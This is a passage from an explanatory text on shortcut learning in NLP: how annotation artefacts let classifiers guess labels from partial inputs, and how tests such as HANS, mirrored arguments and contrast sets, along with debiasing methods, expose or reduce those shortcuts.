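So far the example has simply assumed which feature was the cue. In real text this is a matter of dispute. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if, for every feature xᵢ and every label y,

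p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

The word "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". In the view of Gardner and colleagues, its correlation with praise reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way, and a model that relies on this correlation has learned reviewers' habits rather than how words combine. They accept that using the correlation makes sense if the aim is just to classify reviews accurately, but they object to treating its use as evidence of understanding.

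They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but writers discard a share r of the negative ones because they sound odd. The probability of a positive label given the word becomes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is one half. More examples from the same writers will only make the estimate of that probability more precise. In the statistical test that Gardner and colleagues applied to SNLI, a word that occurs with one label 40% of the time instead of 33% counts as an artefact after about 1,200 occurrences. Even "for" and "to" counted as artefacts, associated with the neutral label. A model fine-tuned on SNLI had learned such associations. When the researchers showed it single words, it gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words most strongly associated with that label than for the least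 associated ones.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this criterion groups together very different correlations. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A model that learned the first correlation will fail on reviews by people who dislike pizza, while one that learned the second would fail only if "amazing" changed its meaning.

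A dataset can also satisfy the criterion even when every word affects the label. Take four equally common sentences about a meal: it "was great" and "wasn't disappointing" (positive), and it "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" (negative). Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but changing any one of them reverses the sentiment. Real reviewers don't negate exactly half of their sentences, so in practice almost every word carries some information about the label. Eisenstein concludes that people can't identify the harmful correlations from statistics alone and also need to know something about the task.

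Schwartz and Stanovsky also point out that a model can learn shortcuts from combinations of words. In a training set consisting of "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", no single word predicts the sentiment, but a model can memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would leave nothing to learn from this dataset. In general, a dataset that balances every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no information about the labels.

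Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the single criterion with two questions. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if a feature that is present were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question:

PN = P(label would no longer be y without the feature | feature present, label y)

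PS = P(label would become y with the feature | feature absent, label not y)

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a good model should ignore it. A negation often has high necessity but low sufficiency, and a good model has to consider it together with the rest of the text.

Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction on MNLI with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They edited the model's internal vectors to erase information about how many words the two sentences in a pair share, and the model's accuracy on difficult pairs fell sharply. Erasing information about an irrelevant "!!" they had planted in the data made little difference. This supports their view that word overlap is part of the evidence a model needs, even though relying on it alone leads to mistakes.

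Much of the disagreement disappears if we define a shortcut as a rule, such as predicting contradiction whenever "not" appears, rather than as a word. Joshi and colleagues are right that a model that understands negation has to use the word "not". Gardner and colleagues are also right that if "not" predicts contradiction in a test set, the test can't distinguish that model from one that only detects the word. It can therefore make sense to balance a test set for a word that every good model should use.

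### A negation, a rating and a medical question

In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", and the correct label is contradiction. To test whether a classifier understood the hypothesis or only looked for the word "not", we can change the premise to "The differential will stay exactly as it is". The hypothesis now follows, so a classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" will get it wrong. Deleting "not" is a weaker test because both kinds of classifier should change their answer. The "not" rule works only where negation and contradiction go together. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), they do in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

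A rating such as "3 out of 10" in a film review is less clearly a shortcut. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a method that searches for small edits that change a classifier's answer. The method showed that a sentiment classifier for film reviews relied heavily on numerical ratings. One edited review was still overwhelmingly positive, but the classifier labeled it negative, apparently because of the score alone.

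Unlike the director's name, the rating is the reviewer's own verdict. It is almost enough to determine the label by itself, but it is often unnecessary because the rest of the review expresses the same opinion. Relying on the rating is sensible if the goal is to find out whether reviewers liked a film, but it is a shortcut if the goal is to measure how well a model understands opinions in prose, and it will fail on reviews without ratings. Even in the first case, the rule has to be more careful than "a low number means a bad review", which would misread "My brother gave it 3 out of 10, but I loved it".

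In the medical case, a model has to answer a question from a passage of evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that language models could answer many yes-or-no biomedical questions without the passage, most likely from facts learned in earlier training. Using those facts is not a shortcut if the purpose is to give correct medical answers, since a drug's effectiveness is not an accident of the dataset. But if the purpose is to report what the passage shows, ignoring the passage is a shortcut, because it scores well only when the passages in the dataset happen to agree with established knowledge. Given a passage about a new trial in which an established drug failed, the model would answer wrongly, and this is when a doctor would most need it to use the evidence.

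## Correct answers from incomplete inputs

If a task requires two pieces of text, a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than guessing. To look for shortcuts in a dataset, researchers delete part of the input from every training and test example, then train and test a new classifier on the rest. If the classifier scores well above chance in this partial-input test, the remaining text is enough to predict some of the answers. This doesn't necessarily mean the data is flawed, since a model may already have learned the answer, as with the medical questions. In the NLI datasets, however, much of the predictive information came from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences.

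### NLI without the premise

Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis such as "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise without seeing the premise. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using fastText, which treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier gave the correct label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres that appeared in the training data and 52.3% on genres that didn't. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35% in each case.

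A better classifier could get more out of the hypotheses. The highest accuracy that any classifier can expect from them is

E_h[ max_y p(y | h) ]

which is the probability of the most likely label y given the hypothesis h, averaged over all hypotheses. This would be one third if no hypothesis favoured any label, and fastText's 67.0% is a rough lower bound on it for SNLI. The premises should give away almost nothing by themselves, because the workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

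To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word w and each label y:

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2020) reports that 78.8% of the hypotheses containing "outdoors" in SNLI's training data are entailments. If a third of all hypotheses are entailments, the PMI is log(0.788 / 0.333), or 0.86 with natural logarithms. A word unrelated to the label would score 0.

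The lists of words suggest how the workers wrote their sentences. For an entailment, they often made the caption vaguer by replacing "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail that the photo might not show, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "sad". For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or described people as asleep, which rules out most other activities. Mentions of cats also indicate a contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

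The instructions may have encouraged some of this. The words "animal" and "outdoors", which were among the strongest signs of entailment, echo the sample entailment. Many of the workers' neutral sentences added a purpose, as the sample neutral sentence did with "to catch a stick".

Length is another clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, so some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the caption. None of these clues is very common, so the classifier must have combined many weak ones.

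The problem extends beyond SNLI and MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tested classifiers that saw only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets. They reported that on six of these, the classifiers did significantly better than always predicting the most common label.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then measured how much the clues helped ordinary NLI models, which receive both sentences. They called a test item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. DIIN, the best of the three models they tested, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts and that the models'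 abilities had been overestimated.

The gap between DIIN's scores on easy and hard items is weaker evidence of shortcut learning than it seems. A model that used only the same clues as fastText would get none of the hard items right. DIIN got almost three quarters of them right, so it must have used something else, most likely the premise. On the easy items, the clues lead to the same label as reading the premise and hypothesis together, so DIIN's 93.4% could come from either. The easy items may also be easier to label from the two sentences together. "Nobody is outdoors" obviously contradicts a caption about dogs in a field, even to a reader who has never noticed that "nobody" predicts that label.

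Newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues reported that RoBERTa scored 82.7% on the same kind of hard SNLI items and 91.7% overall. They also built a stricter test from words and phrases that appear with one label in more than 80% of the training examples containing them. "Video games", for example, appears with the contradiction label 85.2% of the time. RoBERTa scored 98.9% when every such phrase in a hypothesis was associated with the correct label, and 75.8% when all of them were associated with wrong labels.

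Liu and colleagues argued that an unbiased model would do about equally well on both sets, but this assumes that the labels are equally reliable. One of their hard items pairs a caption about a "bare-chested man" with a hypothesis about a man who has no chest hair, and the official label is entailment. Bare-chested only means shirtless, so a careful reader would answer neutral. Items whose wording suggests a different label from the official one are probably mislabeled more often than others, but such mistakes would have to be very common to account for the whole 23-point difference.

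### A near-human score on arguments

Models that see both sentences in SNLI score about 90%, while models that see only the hypothesis score around 70%, so clues in the hypothesis can't explain the highest scores. On a smaller dataset of arguments, models could get most of a near-human score without seeing the argument.

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, collected arguments from readers' comments on *The New York Times*'s website. People who argue for a claim usually give a reason but leave out the assumption, called a warrant, that connects the two. Each item in the dataset has a reason, a claim and two possible warrants, only one of which supports the claim. For example:

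- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Warrant (correct): Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Warrant (alternative): They all redirect to Google.

The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* notes that "redirect to" here means something like "use search results provided by". If every other search engine did that, people couldn't really avoid Google, and the same reason would support the opposite claim. To answer correctly, a model has to know that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly. When 173 people each answered ten questions, they got 79.8% right on average. Those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation got 90.9%.

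Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned the larger BERT model on the 1,210 training items, and its best run answered 77% of the 444 test items correctly. They found this suspicious because the training set did not supply the necessary world knowledge. Their network scored each warrant separately, together with the reason and the claim, and selected the warrant with the higher score. A word that raised the score of any warrant containing it could therefore be enough to determine the answer.

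They measured how useful such a word would be with three quantities. The applicability α of a cue k is the number of items in which k appears in exactly one of the two warrants. Its productivity π is the share of those items in which the warrant containing k is the correct one, and its coverage ξ is the share of all n items to which it applies:

α_k = number of items with k in exactly one warrant

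π_k = (number of those items in which that warrant is correct) / α_k

ξ_k = α_k / n

The strongest single-word cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. So "not" distinguishes the warrants in about 1,260 of the 1,970 items, and the warrant containing it is correct in about 770 of these. A program that chose this warrant whenever it could, and otherwise tossed a coin, would expect an accuracy of

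0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.57

The cue probably comes from how the workers wrote the warrants. They wrote the alternative first, then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original claim. Often the smallest change was to add "not", which put the word in the correct warrant. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, also trace the imbalance to workers who added "not" to reverse a warrant.

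But "not" can't explain BERT's 77% accuracy. The word's productivity was 65% in the training set but only 52% in the test set, where the same program would get 51.5%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and stronger ones in word pairs such as "will not". On the items that were easy for BERT, it depended less on "not" than simpler models did, which suggests it had learned combinations of cues.

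To test how well the model could perform using these combinations, Niven and Kao removed the reason, the claim or both from the training and test data. They ran each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, claim and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

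The best run scored 71% when given only the warrants, even though they contain no argument to complete. Niven and Kao also tried to account for the remaining six points of BERT's best score on the full input. Adding only the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding only the claim raised it by two, for a total of six. Niven and Kao concluded that cues explain BERT's entire performance.

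This sum isn't convincing, because the two gains need not add up and a model that understood the arguments would also gain from seeing the reason. The figures are the best of 20 runs on a test set so small that the sampling error of a single score is about two percentage points. Training was also unstable. Five of the 20 runs with the full input failed to learn, and the median runs did worse with the reason or claim added than with the warrants alone. The 71% shows that most of the score was available without reasoning, but Niven and Kao needed another experiment to show that BERT had not reasoned when given the full input.

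### The mirrored test

Niven and Kao used the fact that the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim. If the claim is changed to "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the reason stays the same, the correct warrant becomes "All other search engines redirect to Google". They added such a counterpart for every item. A classifier that uses only the warrants makes the same choice for both versions, so it gets one right and one wrong, and its accuracy must be 50% whatever cues it has learned. The same is true of a classifier that also uses the reason, because the reason doesn't change either.

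Niven and Kao trained BERT on the complete original items and tested it on the mirrored set. Its best run scored 53% and its median run 50.5%. If a run still got 71% of the original questions right, it must have got only about 30% of the reversed ones right, so it usually chose the same warrant for a claim and its negation. This is direct evidence about a model given the whole argument, unlike the scores from incomplete inputs.

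Earlier systems did no better. Rodrigues and colleagues reran six entries from a 2018 competition on the task. The winner's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 50.0% on the mirrored set, and the other five scored between 46.6% and 55.5%.

Some newer models did much better. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five models on the mirrored data and averaged five runs of each. The larger RoBERTa model scored 81.5%, slightly more than untrained people had scored on the original questions. T5 scored 74.3% and GPT-2 scored 54.0%. Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments therefore holds for that model and training set, but it doesn't rule out a fine-tuned classifier doing well on a version of the task without the warrant cues.

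It is less clear that RoBERTa had learned to reason. A model could answer both the Google question and its mirrored version correctly by choosing the warrant with "not" when the claim contains "not", and the one without it otherwise. Negating a claim reverses both this rule's choice and the correct answer, so mirroring the data does not weaken the rule. Niven and Kao found that models trained on negated claims scored above chance, which they attributed to statistical links between claims and warrants.

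Branco and colleagues also found that models did almost as well on the mirrored task when parts of the input were missing. The models must still have had the claim, since no classifier can beat 50% without it. But a person could also guess that "All other search engines redirect to Google" goes with "Google is a harmful monopoly" without being given the reason, that people can choose not to use Google. A partial-input test exposes a shortcut only if a good answer requires the missing part, and for some of these arguments the reason may not be necessary.

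### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write datasets more cheaply than people, but their writing also has recurring patterns. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) recreated part of SNLI by giving GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as the human workers. They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone.

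| Author of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| Human workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. The phrase contradicts almost any caption about an activity on dry land, such as hiking or cooking. Some of the models' giveaway words came from the instructions. For instance, Mistral's contradictions often contained "couch", which appears in the instructions' sample sentence about the pets.

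These sentences were reasonable answers to the instructions. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with the labels on 94.3% of the GPT-4 examples they checked and 92.7% of the human ones. A dataset can therefore have accurate labels and still be almost useless as a test of inference if some phrases appear mostly with one label, a pattern that checking examples one at a time would not reveal.

The models' hypotheses even contained some of the same clues as human ones. After training only on human hypotheses, BERT scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human ones. Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the models' output for repetition, and more varied instructions might have produced fewer clues. But replacing the human writers with any of the three models made the problem worse.

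### An available shortcut may go unused

A partial-input test involves training a new classifier on incomplete examples, so it can use only the clues that remain. A classifier trained on complete examples might ignore those clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this with giving a student exercises that contain unintended hints. A student who lacks the information needed to solve the exercises has to rely on the hints, but with all the information, the same student may still learn to solve them properly.

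They tested this on a RoBERTa model that scored 91% on SNLI, compared with 70% for a version trained without the premises. They selected items that a model could get right from the hypothesis or from loose collections of words, then rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one item, a little girl walks an ox in a lush green field in the premise and rides it in a desert in the hypothesis. They changed the premise so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which turns the contradiction into an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

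RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right. Its accuracy was 90% when a contradiction had become an entailment, but only 42% when a neutral item had become one. These formerly neutral hypotheses still contained the kind of added detail that workers used in neutral sentences, which may be why the model so often missed that the new premise confirmed them. The percentages for individual kinds of change are imprecise because each is based on 50 items. Even so, the model clearly used the premise most of the time, although its training data contained many clues that would have let it answer without the premise.

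In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test. They took a pair that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced its premise with one from a random example. The new pair is almost always neutral, so a model that keeps its old answer has probably ignored the premise. They preferred this to deleting the premise because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when half of its input is missing. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on one part of the input varied with the task and the data, and that models did not always exploit the clues a dataset contained. Higher accuracy also did not guarantee more attention to the whole input. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate but changed its answer less often after a swap.

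This test is easier to pass than Srikanth and Rudinger's. A random premise is usually about something else, so a model can notice the swap by checking whether the two sentences share a topic. That check isn't enough to notice that a field has become a desert. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes another way to isolate a cue, for language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. The researchers move a suspected cue elsewhere in the record of the agent's work and leave the actual error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible.

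### A low score does not show that the data are clean

Researchers have also used partial-input tests to certify datasets, on the assumption that if a classifier fails without the premise, the dataset requires real inference. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a counterexample by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Together, the two words determine the label:

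| Word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a code word tells a classifier nothing about the label if it sees only one of the sentences. A classifier that saw both could get every item right by memorizing the nine combinations. The rule that matches a "not" in the claim with a "not" in the warrant also requires seeing both.

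Feng and colleagues looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, so one noun was enough to solve about 15% of the items that had seemed to require the premise. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The classifier predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly switched to contradiction when given the noun, presumably because the training set has several captions of people smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which someone cries.

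Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the word "camera" would seem useless to a person. That slightly overstates the case, since people do tend to smile at cameras. But a classifier that relies on the word will be wrong about a photo of a boy crying in front of a camera. No test on the hypotheses alone could have uncovered this rule.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) shows how much such a pattern can matter in fact verification, where a classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to settle it. Examples with the last label need evidence that doesn't settle the claim, and the paper examines the effects of different ways of supplying it. One way is to insert a fixed placeholder where the evidence should be, which a classifier could spot without reading the claim. Another is to use a random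 passage, in which case neither the claim nor the passage looks unusual alone, and only the mismatch between their topics reveals the label.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on scientific claims with each kind of evidence. They tested it on 54 examples whose evidence human annotators had judged related to the claim but insufficient. After training with placeholders, the model recognized none of these as insufficient, although it had made no errors on new examples with placeholders. After training with random passages, it recognized 21.6%. Training examples that included passages sharing many words with the claim without settling it raised this to 69.1%, and a mixture of all the kinds of evidence they had constructed raised it to 91.5%.

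The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that can do the task from a prompt. Before fine-tuning, it recognized 96.3% of the 54 examples, partly because it answered "not enough information" too often. After fine-tuning on the placeholder examples, it recognized 1.1%, while its score on new placeholder examples rose to 100%. The researchers deliberately chose placeholders as an extreme case, but the result shows that fine-tuning on labels can replace a skill the model already has with a shortcut, even as its score on matching test data rises.

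## Counterexample tests and attempts to train shortcuts away

A partial-input test can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether an existing classifier uses it. Testing that requires complete examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Srikanth and Rudinger ran such counterexample tests with rewritten premises, and Niven and Kao ran them with mirrored arguments.

Suppose there are two labels, and the shortcut's answer s(x) differs from the correct one for every item x in the test. A classifier f is then wrong exactly when it agrees with the shortcut:

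acc(f) = 1 − P(f(x) = s(x))

A classifier that was guessing on these items would score about 50%. A score near zero means that it consistently makes the same mistake. The suspected shortcut would explain this, but so would any other rule that gives the same answers on these items.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the test on which the hundred BERTs later behaved so differently. It targets three rules that a classifier might learn from MNLI:

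- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. ("The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor.")
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. ("The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced.")
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept.")

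The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the overlap rule. All three work well on MNLI's training set:

| Rule | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because a classifier can handle 133 of them with a second shortcut. In those 133, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the classifier can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears.

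The strict overlap rule covers only 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. A classifier may therefore have learned a looser rule from the rest of the data, namely that entailment becomes more likely as the sentences share more words.

McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS sentence pairs from 30 templates, ten for each rule, with 1,000 pairs per template. The hypothesis follows from the premise in five of each rule's templates and doesn't in the other five. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a classifier couldn't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant construction, and they made sure that no pair for a broad rule also fit a narrower one.

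"Right for the Wrong Reasons" used a test set called HANS to evaluate four models trained on MNLI: BERT and three older networks. One of the older networks ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, and one received a grammatical analysis of each sentence. All four models were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases.

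BERT did better than the others on overlap, but unevenly. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected "The lawyer danced". (The exact figures depend on the training run, as the hundred BERTs showed.)

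People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors differed from the models' errors. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they were not accepting every hypothesis that reused the premise's words.

Every HANS hypothesis reuses the words of its premise, so the scores alone can't distinguish a classifier that relies on overlap from one that answers "entailment" to any short, artificial-sounding pair. Overlap is the more likely explanation, because Joshi and colleagues found that erasing information about shared words from RoBERTa's vectors strongly affected its accuracy on difficult MNLI pairs.

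### Edited test items and human adversaries

HANS can only detect the three rules its designers thought of. A more general approach is to edit real test items slightly so that the correct answer reverses. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts, usually the dataset's own creators, edited each item by hand without consulting a model. In one film review, they changed a complaint that the film fails to connect with its audience into praise for the deep connection it creates. Most of the other wording stayed the same, including any accidental clues.

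The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it gets every version right. On 488 film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the pairs. Each edit reversed the correct label, and there were only two labels, so a model that got just one version right must have given both the same label. BERT did this in most of the remaining pairs. The researchers themselves scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not harder for people.

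A contrast set can reveal a fault but can't show that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible edit. It also doesn't identify the cue that misled the model.

Nie and colleagues built ANLI by having writers search for a model's weaknesses. Each writer received a passage and a target label, typed a hypothesis, and saw the probabilities the model assigned to the three labels. The writer kept trying until the model was wrong or the attempts ran out. Other people then checked the label. Between the three rounds, the researchers added the new examples to the training data and trained a stronger model for writers to attack.

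The RoBERTa model from the second round scored only 19.3% on that round's test set, well below chance. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than BERT's score on HANS, because the writers kept test items that a model got wrong, and any kind of weakness could have caused those errors. An expert who analysed 500 examples from each round judged that 58% of them involved outside facts or additional reasoning, so missing knowledge probably accounts for many of the errors.

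### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The strongest alternative to building a readable classifier is to remove the shortcut from an unreadable one. If a classifier learned the overlap rule because few MNLI examples contradict it, training on more that do should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to the training data, equal to about 8% of MNLI's size, none of which appeared in the test. BERT then performed very well on HANS, so its architecture had not caused its earlier failure. Its accuracy on MNLI was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before.

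To check whether BERT had only memorized the templates, the researchers retrained it with some of them left out. It did well on new pairs that depended on an opening adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". But when the added data included passive sentences only with hypotheses that didn't follow from them, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences with hypotheses that did. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

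The added examples also improved BERT's accuracy on a set of comparisons from outside HANS, such as whether one animal being nastier than another implies the reverse. Accuracy improved greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

Training on ANLI gave similarly mixed results. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the second-round test from 25.4% to 48.9% and barely changed its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI. However, a version given only the hypotheses scored 46.3%, so the hypotheses in ANLI's training data must contain their own clues to the labels. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap between the two scores to the test's difficulty, but most of the improvement was possible without the passage.

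Independent tests better indicate what RoBERTa had gained. Adding ANLI to its training data raised its score on a numerical reasoning test from 62.1% to 80.6% but left its score on a word-overlap test at about 67%.

### Training against a biased model

Another approach keeps the data and changes the training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a deliberately biased model that could see only the shortcut. For HANS, its input was a handful of measurements of how closely the words of the two sentences matched. They then froze this model and trained the main classifier as its partner, combining their probabilities in what is called a product of experts:

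p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's list of label probabilities and b is the biased model's. The formula multiplies the two lists label by label and rescales the result to sum to one. Training computes the loss from p̂ but updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time.

Suppose the correct label is entailment, and an untrained main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. In ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entailment score is 0.33 − 1 = −0.67. Now suppose the biased model gives entailment 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each. The combined probabilities are also 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the derivative shrinks to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The main model learns little from this item because the biased model already gives the correct label a high probability. If the correct label is contradiction, the derivative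 for the contradiction score is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so an exception to the shortcut has more than nine times the influence of an item that fits it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 items with a 90% reliable cue, the pushes on the cue's weight cancelled out once the model had learned the cue. With a product of experts, they cancel out from the start because the biased model has already learned the cue. This leaves no net push for the main model to learn it too. But the main model also learns less about everything else from the ordinary items. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively reduces the amount of training data.

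The mathematical justification assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of the rest of the input. To test what happens when this assumption fails, the researchers added to MNLI an artificial word that usually indicated the label and a second marker that showed when the word was random. The main model learned to cancel out the partner model's prediction in the random cases. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that the word indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned 33%.

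In a more elaborate version, the main model learns how much weight to give its partner's prediction on each item. This solved the problem, but on some other datasets the model learned to give its partner almost no weight. A penalty prevented this, but the researchers had to choose its strength using the test set, which makes those results look better than they would be in practice.

The effect on HANS was modest. BERT's accuracy over the whole test, including the pairs where the overlap rule is right, rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method multiplies each item's loss by one minus the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. It did slightly better on both, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI.

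Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, weighted each item by 1/P(y | h), where P(y | h) is the probability of its label y given only the hypothesis h. Under their assumptions, this is equivalent to training on a dataset whose hypotheses reveal nothing about the labels. The method narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard SNLI items from 20 points to 5, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the easy items from 93.5% to 80.7%. Accuracy on the hard items rose from 73.8% to 75.4%. On two datasets collected in other ways, the improvement was less than a point.

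In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026), Mathew trained a small model on SNLI and measured its bias by how often its answers matched those of a hypothesis-only model. Product-of-experts training reduced this share from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%.

This is weak evidence, partly because the method isn't really a product of experts. It gives an item less weight when the hypothesis-only model is confident, even when that model is wrong, so it also down-weights the exceptions the main model most needs to learn from.

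The study also gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. The first can't be right for the model used in the comparison. Classifiers with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be correct on at least 46.8% of the items, and they agree whenever both are correct, so their agreement couldn't be as low as 45.00%. If the second figure is right, the hypothesis-only model picked up far fewer of SNLI's clues than other models have, since BERT scores about 70% from the hypotheses alone. Training against it would leave most of the clues unaddressed.

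### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires no biased model. Instead, it uses training data from several sources, called environments, and favours rules that work equally well in all of them. In the version that Grunenwald and colleagues tested in November 2026, training minimizes

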